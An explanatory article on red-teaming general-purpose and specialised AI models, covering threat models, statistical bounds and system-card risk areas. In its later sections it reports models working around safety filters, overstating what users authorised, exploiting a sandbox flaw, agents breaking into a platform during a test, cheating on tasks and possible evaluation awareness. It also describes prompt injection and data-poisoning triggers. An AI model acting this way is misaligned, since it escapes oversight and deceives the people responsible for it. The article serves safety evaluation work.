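# Red-teaming general-purpose and specialised AI models: scope, methods and resources

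## What is red-teaming, and what makes a model general-purpose or specialised?

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and look for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a model (a program that has learned its behaviour from data) or a product that contains one. A red team might try to persuade a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, or alter a photograph until an image classifier mislabels it.

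AI models differ in the range of tasks they can do. The ones behind ChatGPT and Claude can attempt almost any task that a user can put into words, and the most capable models of this kind at any given time are called frontier models. Other models do one job, such as sorting scam web pages from honest ones. How well a test for one kind of model suits another depends on what "red-teaming" and "specialised" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

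### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century tabletop war game of the Prussian army in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

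After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the term "red team", which had meant a group that plays the enemy, also came to mean a group that questions its own organization's plans. The Pentagon set up red-team units to guard against groupthink, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions.

In computer security, red-teaming still mostly meant acting as an adversary. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an outsider would, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. In a single exercise, a modern cyber red team may scan a network, send staff fake emails and try to get into the building. Feffer and colleagues distinguish this from penetration testing, in which experts look for flaws in a computer system. A red team starts from a model of the adversary and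 maps the weaknesses that adversary could exploit.

Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, well before chatbots built on large language models (models that generate text) were widely known. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team first looked for ordinary security holes and for evasion attacks, which are inputs crafted to make a classifier get them wrong. As models became more capable, the team also began testing for harmful content, including hate speech and self-harm. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on more than 100 products.

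The term "red-teaming" became widely known in 2023, when DEF CON, a hackers' conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, and a US executive order defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order counted discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour as flaws. By then the common meaning had moved far from the one in cybersecurity, where a red team tries to get into a system. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University observes that, to many people, an AI red team is a group that tries to get unwanted output from a model.

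Companies' practices vary more than that description suggests. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found little agreement on goals or methods. The testers included handpicked specialists, crowdworkers and language models used to attack other language models. The researchers conclude that red-teaming is useful as a loose set of activities, but that presenting it as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

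### Must a red team play the enemy?

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) call emulating adversaries "the defining feature of red-teaming" and argue that AI red teams should rejoin the security profession. As part of their case, they compare 99 papers about AI red-teaming with 69 about cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system or first agreeing goals and rules with the host, as cyber teams do, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Real attackers ignore this division and target the weakest part of a system, which may be unrelated to the model, such as outdated video software.

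Majumdar and colleagues take the opposite view, drawing on the older military tradition of questioning plans. They see red-teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that security specialists narrowed to finding ways to break systems. They argue that it should begin before anyone writes code, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all, and that it should include lawyers and managers.

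Microsoft's practice falls between these positions. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their framework "does not assume adversarial intent", because a tester may imitate either a scammer or an ordinary user who encounters a failure by accident. In one operation, testers played the role of someone in distress during long conversations with a chatbot. They think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who never asked for it than when someone worked to extract it.

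Much of this disagreement disappears once the tester is distinguished from the role they play. A tester who plays a grieving user to find out where a chatbot fails is still working against the chatbot, so the exercise is adversarial even though the character is harmless. Most participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 also agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though CSET notes that some practitioners disagree. Whether the early review that Majumdar and colleagues describe counts as red-teaming is still disputed. The review may well be worth doing, but no system exists to attack at that stage, and calling it red-teaming makes it hard to know what a company has done when it reports that it "red-teamed" a model.

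### Benchmarks and elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items scored in a fixed way. Every model gets the same items, so their scores can be compared, but a benchmark covers only harms that somebody has already thought of and written down. Red-teamers can change their approach after each reply and follow up on unexpected failures. When Bullwinkel and colleagues wondered whether a persuasive model could run scams, they had no suitable benchmark. They used a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and then connected the model to speech software so that it could talk aloud with a victim. Such findings can later become benchmark items.

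Red-teaming is harder to distinguish from benchmarking in the software that testers use. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and related tools, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. Some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, work much like benchmarks, sending a prepared collection of attacks and counting how many succeed. Others, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, provide a framework in which testers write their own tests. A prepared collection is quick and repeatable, but it cannot adapt during a conversation and becomes outdated unless a developer keeps adding new attacks.

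Elicitation means drawing out the most that a model can do, so that tests do not understate its abilities. CSET notes that people often use the word interchangeably with red-teaming, but the two measure different things. If a model refuses to help design a toxin, the refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that attempt, not whether the model knows how to design one. To find out, testers may use a helpful-only version, a copy without the usual safeguards, and give it good instructions and tools. Red-teaming the protected version then shows how hard it is for an outsider to reach whatever ability the elicitation uncovered. CSET suggests that exercises meant to test safeguards should perhaps always include an unprotected version for comparison.

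Either kind of work can reveal a weakness in a model, but neither can prove the model safe. A failed attack shows only that these testers did not find a working attack in the time and with the tools they had.

### Threat models

Red-teaming requires a threat model before testing starts, to define what would count as a failure. The threat model describes who might cause harm, with what access, by what route and with what result. CSET divides the threat model into six elements and fills them in for two real exercises on language models.

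| Element | Company assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | A language model tied into a firm's core functions | A language model with some legal knowledge and a chat window |
| Privileges | Reads, writes and sends email; has access to private company data | Converses with users |
| Actors | Attackers who know something about the system and want the data | Ordinary users, perhaps with no legal training |
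| Vulnerability | Follows hidden instructions to fetch data and send it out | Gives false legal information |
| Impact | Finances, customer details or plans leak | Users act on the advice and may face fines or court sanctions |
| Defence | Ignore malicious instructions in emails; alert human staff | Decline to give legal advice; point to reputable sources |

The attack on the company assistant is a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. A team preparing for it would write emails containing hidden instructions. That skill doesn't help with testing the chatbot, where the danger is a confident wrong answer to a sincere question, so the team needs someone who knows the law.

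CSET compares the choice to that of a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars would give the team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about someone persuading an employee to open the door would give them personnel files. Lockpicks could even spoil the second test, since an employee who noticed them would become suspicious. A bank that tests for the wrong kind of intruder is reassured but learns very little about its security.

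Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with the impact and work backwards to the ways it could come about. Sinha and colleagues criticise AI researchers for often skipping this step. For instance, jailbreak researchers may report a slightly higher attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result) without checking whether the attacker could have found the same material through a web search.

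### What counts as general-purpose

The European Union's AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the developer releases the model, but it excludes models still in research or prototyping.

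A developer cannot easily check a phrase like "significant generality". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer an indicative test with two parts:

- Training the model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

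The amount of computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) multiplied by the number of training examples. The Commission chose 10²³ because it is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. This is a hundredth of the level at which the Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds further duties. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives the same figure after the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission includes language in the test because it reasons that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings so wide a range of abilities.

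The Commission's examples show how the test works at the edges. Each of the following models took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold:

- A model that only transcribes speech passes both parts, since its output is text. It is still not general-purpose, because transcription is a narrow task.
- A model that only plays chess passes on computation and fails on output. Its narrow range of tasks confirms that it falls outside.
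- A model that only simulates weather patterns falls outside for the same reasons as the chess player.

Conversely, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of things well. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy, and its guidelines do not bind the courts.

These criteria measure how broad a model is, not how dangerous. A model that writes DNA sequences would probably fail the indicative test, however much harm its output could do, because it produces neither language nor pictures in the ordinary sense.

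### Four kinds of specialised model

Any model built, adapted or deployed for one task or field can be called "specialised". The label covers four quite different things.

A narrow predictive model learns one task and gives a fixed kind of output. A phishing detector, for example, classifies a web page as a scam or not, so the only wrong output an attacker can cause is a misclassification.

A scientific foundation model is trained on data from one scientific field and can perform many tasks within that field, but almost none outside it. For example, biologists can use a model trained on DNA to estimate the effect of a mutation or to propose a new sequence.

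A derived model is a general-purpose model that somebody has trained further (fine-tuned) for one field, such as medicine. The extra training adds skill in that field but does not necessarily remove the model's other abilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) allows that a model fine-tuned to excel at a specific task may still count as general-purpose.

A narrow product is an application that uses a general-purpose model for one job and restricts it with instructions, filters and permissions. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a language model could help with creative writing or summarise patients' records, and that summarising the records carries far greater risk even though the model is the same.

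Some specialised models, such as phishing detectors and DNA models, can do only a narrow range of tasks. Others, such as medical assistants and record summarisers, may be narrow only in what they are meant to do. The AI Act calls this the "intended purpose", which is the use that a provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A chess program cannot write a phishing email, but a shop's customer-service bot may be fully able to, in which case only its safeguards prevent it from writing one for a customer. A tester who checks only the bot's intended purpose will therefore test too little of its behaviour.

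Testers may overlook DNA models and similar specialised models entirely. CSET observes that discussions of red-teaming often leave out specialised scientific models, even though researchers use them widely. Some forms of red-teaming do not suit these models, and others have not yet been tried on them. CSET also suspects that scientific models are left out because debates about AI safety centre on highly capable general-purpose models, whereas scientific models have narrower uses and relatively few users. Having few users makes frequent problems less likely, but the worst case could still be severe, since a single capable user with a harmful aim may be enough to cause it.

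## Why do broad capabilities call for wider testing?

A phishing detector can fail by letting a scam page through or by blocking a legitimate one. A general-purpose model's possible failures can't be listed so briefly, because its output can take almost any form. This is one reason given for testing general models more widely. The others are that broad abilities open more routes to harm, developers cannot foresee every use, and a flaw in one model spreads to every product that uses the model.

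### The four premises

The more a model can do, the more of its abilities people can use to cause harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, notes that severe risks change as models become more capable and people use them in more settings. Harm can also come from a combination of abilities. In one test, a helpful-only version of the model ran a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting, which required it to open social media accounts, write posts, track the response and adapt when the platform banned accounts. Most of these are everyday marketing skills. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of abilities, since ten abilities make 45 pairs and twenty make 190.

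Open-ended output makes it impossible to list all the failures beforehand. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ sequences of ten words. Most are gibberish, but far too many remain for anyone to sort into safe and unsafe. Some failures are also hard to imagine until they happen. In election tests on Fable 5.1, a user repeatedly asked for a list of political supporters with made-up identities. The model kept declining, which a tester who only counted refusals would have recorded as a success, but its refusals described how someone could put such a list together.

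Developers also have to guess what people will do with a model. CSET points out that a company planning a red-team exercise is predicting its model's effects on the world, and that this prediction shapes who joins the team and what they test. The guess is harder when other companies build products on the model and write their own instructions for it, because those instructions can greatly change how often the model helps with harmful requests. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests with no accompanying instructions, 5.3% of its replies gave some help towards the harm, compared with 0.5% when it used the instructions from its own chat application.

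When testers miss a flaw in a model, every product that uses the model may inherit it. An attacker can send an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes, and it may work on every AI assistant that summarises it. Wide use increases the harm a missed flaw can do, but not the number of places testers need to look. Some specialised models are widely used too. If a hundred banks buy the same face-checking software, they all have the same flaws. Wide use is therefore a reason to test any model carefully, but the case for testing general models more broadly has to rest on the other three premises.

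### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to test a general assistant. According to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic tests single harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas, including illegal substances and targeted violence. The company's plan uses the same numbers of languages and policy areas. This example also assumes two conversation formats (a single request and a long exchange) and three surfaces where the model works (a chat window, a coding tool and a web browser). If the model can fail in any policy area in any language, format and surface, the plan has 16 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 672 combinations.

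A face-liveness detector, by comparison, checks whether a bank's customer on camera is a live person or a fake. If it faces six kinds of fake (a printed photograph, a picture on a screen, a replayed video, a paper mask, a silicone mask and a deepfake), there are six combinations to test.

Results for Fable 5.1 suggest that formats and surfaces should be tested separately. In the company's chat application, the model gave harmless answers to all 300 harmful requests about elections when each was sent on its own. In longer conversations on the same topic, in which a simulated user kept pressing, it behaved appropriately 88% of the time. The AI security company Gray Swan also found differences between surfaces when it tried prompt injections that it had selected from public competitions. An attacker with 15 tries had a 4.1% chance of success when the model operated a computer through its screen,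 compared with 0.3% when it was writing code.

### The rule of three

Testing each combination once is easy, but it is hard to test each one often enough to learn something from an absence of failures. Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, a 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

To derive it, let *p* be the chance that one test ends in failure. The chance of passing a single test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

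(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the tests would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

Now give each system 30,000 tests, spread evenly over its combinations, and suppose that it passes them all.

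| | Assistant | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 672 | 6 |
| Tests per combination | About 45 | 5,000 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate of each combination | About 6.7% | 0.06% |
| Tests needed to bring every bound down to 0.06% | 3.36 million | 30,000 |

For the same amount of work, the assistant's bound is more than a hundred times looser. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give an exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which lowers the assistant's figure slightly, to 6.5%. Writing about small medical trials, they warn researchers not to conclude that a treatment is harmless just because a few patients had no side effects.

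Each bound in the table applies to only one combination. To be 95% confident about all of them together, a tester would have to accept bounds of about 19% for the assistant and 0.1% for the detector. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, such as age groups. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the bound is 0.1%, but if only 100 of those patients are over 80, the bound for that group is 3%.

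The tests also have to be independent, and repeated attacks often are not. Anthropic reports ten attempts at prompt injection in each of 110 web-browsing scenarios, none of which succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on. Counting all 1,100 attempts gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate. But attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common, and counting each scenario once raises the bound to 2.7%.

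### When the attacker chooses where to look

The assistant and the detector have the same results over all 30,000 tests, so the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.01% for both. That figure is useful to someone whose requests resemble the mix of tests, but an attacker has no reason to match that mix and will look for the weakest combination.

If each combination independently has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could exploit, the detector, with six combinations, has about a 6% chance of at least one flaw (1 − 0.99⁶). The assistant, with 672, has about a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁷²), and the expected number of flaws is between six and seven. Even 69 combinations would make a flaw more likely than not. To reduce the assistant's risk to 6%, its developer would have to cut the chance of a flaw in each combination from 1% to about 0.009%.

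Attackers can also try repeatedly. In Gray Swan's tests across all surfaces, the chance of a successful injection against Fable 5.1 rose from 0.1% with one attempt to 1.0% with 15.

### How well does the argument hold up?

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that flaws occur independently. A trick that gets drug advice out of a model in French may well work in Hindi too. If the 672 combinations formed 20 equal groups, each either wholly sound or wholly flawed, the chance of at least one flaw would fall from almost 100% to 18%. The expected number of flawed combinations would stay the same, however, because each flaw would affect about 34 combinations at once. A universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a field, is a flaw of this kind.

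Testers could do less work if they knew in advance which results were correlated, but they often don't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in long conversations, the model did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A tester who had retested only biological weapons would have got the wrong idea about the other two areas.

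Another objection is that real attackers do not pick their inputs at random, so a bound from random tests may not apply to them. Tests on Fable 5.1 show how large the difference can be. Gray Swan had an automated attacker make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. About 9% of the attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 31 scenarios at least once. A stronger attacker, with longer and more varied training, succeeded in 57% of its attempts at the same scenarios and broke 38. These figures are for the model without its detectors for injected instructions. With the detectors on, the success rates fell to 2% and 13%. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker harsher than real conditions because it had trained on the same scenarios it attacked.

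The reliability of a bound therefore depends on the attacker's skill, for the detector's 0.06% as much as for the assistant's 6.7%. The remedy is to use skilled attackers who adapt to what they find. Each combination then takes more effort to test, which makes it harder to cover all 672.

A good threat model can shorten the list. If a team cut the 672 combinations to the 60 most worrying, it could run 500 tests on each and bring the bound down to 0.6%, but it would learn little about the rest. *Red-teaming*, an essay by a practitioner, illustrates the choice with cyberattacks. A team might spend all its time on whether a model will help create an open redirect, a link on a trusted site that can send visitors to a malicious one. It would then know that subject well but not know whether the model would help build a phishing site. If the team tried many kinds of attack instead, it would understand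 each one less well.

Shortening the list is also riskier for a general model. A tester can leave malware off the detector's list because the detector cannot write any, but leaving a combination off the assistant's list assumes that nobody will exploit it or that little harm will follow if they do. Letting testers choose what to test can also leave gaps. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one area because harmful output was easy to get there, and warn that harder areas may go completely untested. CSET suggests reducing the work by closely restricting what the model can do instead of listing what it must not do.

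The comparison of 672 with six also makes the detector look easier to test than it is. A narrow task can have an enormous number of possible inputs. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms. Testers have found ways to beat Go-playing systems, even though these have only one task. Each fake face could also appear in different lighting and on different phones. With five kinds of lighting and ten phones, the detector would have 300 combinations and a bound of 3% for each. The ratio between the two systems depends on how finely a tester divides each problem, so the exact figures do not measure how much more testing a general model needs.

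The stronger reason for wider testing is that a general model can make more kinds of mistakes. All 300 of the detector's combinations could lead to the same mistake, accepting a fake. One team with masks, screens and phones could try them, and anyone could see whether a fake was accepted. The assistant's combinations range from drug advice to election fraud, in seven languages, so testing them takes people who know each subject and language well enough to recognise a harmful answer.

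The number of combinations also doesn't measure how bad each failure would be. In the browser tests on Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios, and Anthropic judged all 10 to be low-severity. A single flaw that helped someone make a weapon would matter more than all of these. A model's breadth affects how many areas a red team has to test, but the possible harm should determine how thoroughly it tests each one. A specialised model with few areas to test may therefore need the deeper search, as some biological models do.

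### Why a clean result does not prove safety

One successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a record of failed attacks doesn't prove that it has none. That would require testing every possible input or finding a mathematical proof that covers them all. CSET therefore recommends treating red-teaming results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions".

Failed attacks are evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the attacks were. If a combination has a 1% chance of containing a flaw and the tests would catch 90% of such flaws, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If the tests would catch only 10%, the chance falls only to about 0.9%. Medical researchers have the same problem with trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such research, advises asking how thoroughly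 the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

Unlike a drug, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also warns that some forms of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected.

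A model's good test results may also not hold for the product built around it. When a filter in Fable 5.1's safeguards detects a possible cyberattack, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding tests with the stronger attacker, the older model handled about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Treating those requests as independent tests would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the success rate per request, yet 57% of attempts against the whole system succeeded. The safeguard against cyberattacks had apparently left the system more exposed to a different risk.

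Findings like this support the view of Majumdar and colleagues that red teams should examine whole systems as well as models. They also argue that testing before release cannot anticipate every problem, because threats and users' behaviour change, so companies need to keep monitoring a system after release.

### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues described the use of red-teaming to quiet regulators' concerns as security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They accepted that companies might be using red-teaming effectively in private.

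Their evidence came from six exercises, each of which covered only a limited set of weaknesses. Companies published specific examples of harmful output in just three cases and full costs in none, and it was often hard to tell whether they had fixed what the testers found. Every exercise uncovered problems, but none led the company to hold back its model. The researchers add that red-teaming alone cannot address some harms, such as algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same system. If every employer screened applicants with one model, the same person might be turned down everywhere, and an attack on the model would not reveal the pattern.

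The same six exercises also provide the best defence of red-teaming, because each revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. It is therefore fair to call red-teaming theatre when a company presents it as a guarantee, but that does not show that the testing itself is useless.

Later writers have largely accepted this criticism and looked for ways to answer it. CSET observes that when a company promises to red-team a model for safety, people often assume the model will be safe afterwards. Red-teaming is only an attempt to measure security, and any improvement has to come from what the company does next. Majumdar and colleagues say the company should track the problems, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes have not caused new ones. They call red-teaming without these steps "merely a performative exercise".

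*Red-teaming* acknowledges that two exercises on the same model can differ too much in scope, access and time to compare usefully, but argues that the practice still provides a "signal of risk" that can guide defences. For example, a developer might add a filter where testers broke through, or a government might spend more on preparing for biological threats.

Better reporting can address part of this criticism. The Fable 5.1 card gives failure rates for different surfaces and attackers and includes results worse than those of earlier models. But Feffer and colleagues also asked developers to name the significant risk areas that their testers knew about but did not try. Such disclosure matters most for general-purpose models. If a company states that it tested a liveness detector against six kinds of fake, a bank can see that it did not test any others. If the company states only that it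 red-teamed a general assistant, customers cannot tell which of the hundreds of combinations it tested.

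## Which risks are tested in each kind of model?

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers subjects from biological weapons to eating disorders in more than 200 pages. It also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, which Anthropic offers directly only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the model can do, and Fable to learn what the public will encounter.

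Most of the harms in the card have one of four sources: a malicious user, an outsider who attacks the user through the model, bad output that hurts an ordinary user, and the model acting on its own. The source determines what role a tester should play, and some subjects need more than one role. To test child safety, for example, a red team might pose as an adult who wants to exploit children or as a lonely thirteen-year-old.

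### Users who mean harm

A small group could kill a great many people with a chemical or biological weapon, and Anthropic regards scarce expertise as the main barrier to developing new ones. A model might supply that expertise. Anthropic therefore uses two thresholds:

- **CB-1:** the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon.
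- **CB-2:** the model could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

As a precaution, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, but judges that it falls short of CB-2. On virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. However, specialists who planned attacks with its help found that it rarely produced new ideas and that some of its figures for doses and yields were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, so a novice would probably benefit less from it than the virology score suggests.

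Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Without knowing that, outsiders can see that scores are rising but not how close the model is to CB-2.

Cyberattack is a more immediate concern because some models on general release have already reached the top level of their developer's scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. This meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires it to reduce the risk sufficiently before releasing a model that reaches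 the lower "High" threshold. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It still set the model's cybersecurity filters with a wide safety margin, so they also block some harmless requests.

Developers also test for help with more ordinary crimes, such as fraud, which need less expertise and tempt more people. Some of these tests involve agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent may be able to commit a fraud that a chatbot could only explain. In Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models.

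Because people don't always state their intentions, OpenAI's tests include conversations about violence and self-harm in which the danger is clear only when the messages are read together. Testers who send only openly harmful requests would miss a model's failure to recognise this kind of danger.

### Outsiders who attack the user

In a prompt injection, a model may follow an attacker's hidden instructions using an innocent user's permissions. The risk therefore grows as people give models access to their files, accounts and browsers.

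In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% previously. At that rate, an attacker who targeted a million inboxes would still succeed about 2,100 times.

OpenAI also uses "prompt injection" for users' own attempts to override a developer's instructions. Testing for these attacks requires a tester to act as a dishonest user, so a single "prompt injection" score can combine two different threats.

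### Ordinary users

A model can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic tests how Fable and Mythos respond to people who may be suicidal or have an eating disorder. It also checks for political bias, reliance on stereotypes and problems with elections. A biased answer can harm people who don't use the model, such as job applicants when an employer asks a model to rank them.

OpenAI's tests for users under 18 cover six areas:

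- sexual content
- emotional reliance on the model
- eating disorders
- gore
- self-harm
- age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges

Some of these tests need different standards for minors than for adults. A romantic role-play acceptable for an adult counts as a failure if the user is probably fourteen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for two related models, also has sections on health, mental health and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

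Developers add to these lists as they learn how people use their products. People were already confiding in chatbots when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company acknowledged that it still needed better tests for emotional distress. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added benchmarks for mental health and emotional reliance, after the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts.

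Refusing to answer can also be harmful. A model that declined every question about suicide would pass a crude safety test, but it wouldn't help a parent worried about a child. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both measure how often their models refuse legitimate requests.

### Models that act on their own

Anthropic is concerned about a model that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive systems, and that can pursue a goal and hide what it is doing. Such a model could cause serious harm without a malicious user. The company checks for this with simulated tasks and by monitoring how its own staff use the model.

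The monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. In a separate incident, an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this incident as low severity.

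Misconduct by a model is more dangerous if the model is skilled at cyberattack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then introduced strict controls on training and evaluation, and its later protections against cyberattack cover both misuse by people and misconduct by the model. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate is still "low" for Mythos 5.2, whose system card includes tests of sandbox escapes and of how the model handles impossible tasks.

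Cheating on ordinary work can be an early sign of the same problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results for dozens of models, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gray Swan classes this as a loss-of-control risk, although much of the cheating would only leave a customer with bad work.

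### Where the lists differ

The risk from automated research doesn't fit any of the four sources. Anthropic worries that a model able to do the work of large, top-tier research teams could threaten international security or suddenly shift the balance of power, for example by speeding up work on weapons or on AI itself. The developer could cause this by using its own model successfully, without any misuse or malfunction.

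Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold. The company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its research, and the model was not close to replacing its scientists and engineers. Mowshowitz disputes the same decision about Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. The central estimate is just below a doubling, so the decision depends on how Anthropic treats the uncertainty.

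OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models in the card are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is rated High for self-improvement. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with that self-improvement rating. Each company sets its own thresholds, so these labels do not show whose model is better at AI research.

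Gray Swan lists four catastrophic risks (chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five general ones (security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias). Every list includes chemical and biological weapons, and all three organisations test for harmful content and for misbehaviour by the model.

The main disagreements are about which risks count as severe. Gray Swan treats manipulation as potentially catastrophic and Anthropic has a threshold for it, but OpenAI does not include it in its three tracked categories. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also names manipulation, along with cyberattack, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Gray Swan has no separate area for cyberattack or automated research. It may lack one for automated research because measuring how much a model speeds up a company's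 research requires access to the company's staff and records, but that would not explain why it lacks one for cyberattack.

### What changes for a specialised model

A tumour classifier receives a scan and returns a probability that it shows cancer. It cannot write malware, persuade a voter or break out of a sandbox, so a red team can drop those tests without trying them. Four other risks remain:

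- **Evasion:** someone alters a scan so that the classifier misreads it, perhaps to support a false insurance claim.
- **Data poisoning:** someone slips doctored examples into the training data. The classifier might learn, for instance, that any scan with a certain mark in the corner is healthy.
- **Privacy leaks:** an outsider studies the classifier's answers to work out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data, which could reveal that the patient had cancer.
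- **Unequal error rates:** the classifier misses more tumours in some groups of patients than in others.

Evasion is a well-understood threat but still hard to stop. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, note that image classifiers remained vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their input more than a decade after researchers discovered the problem.

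An average can hide unequal error rates. Suppose that 1,000 people with tumours have scans, 900 from one group and 100 from another, and that the classifier finds 950 of the tumours, a detection rate of 95%. It might have found 873 of the 900 in the larger group (97%) and only 77 of the 100 in the smaller one (77%). A red team would have to report results for each group to notice the difference.

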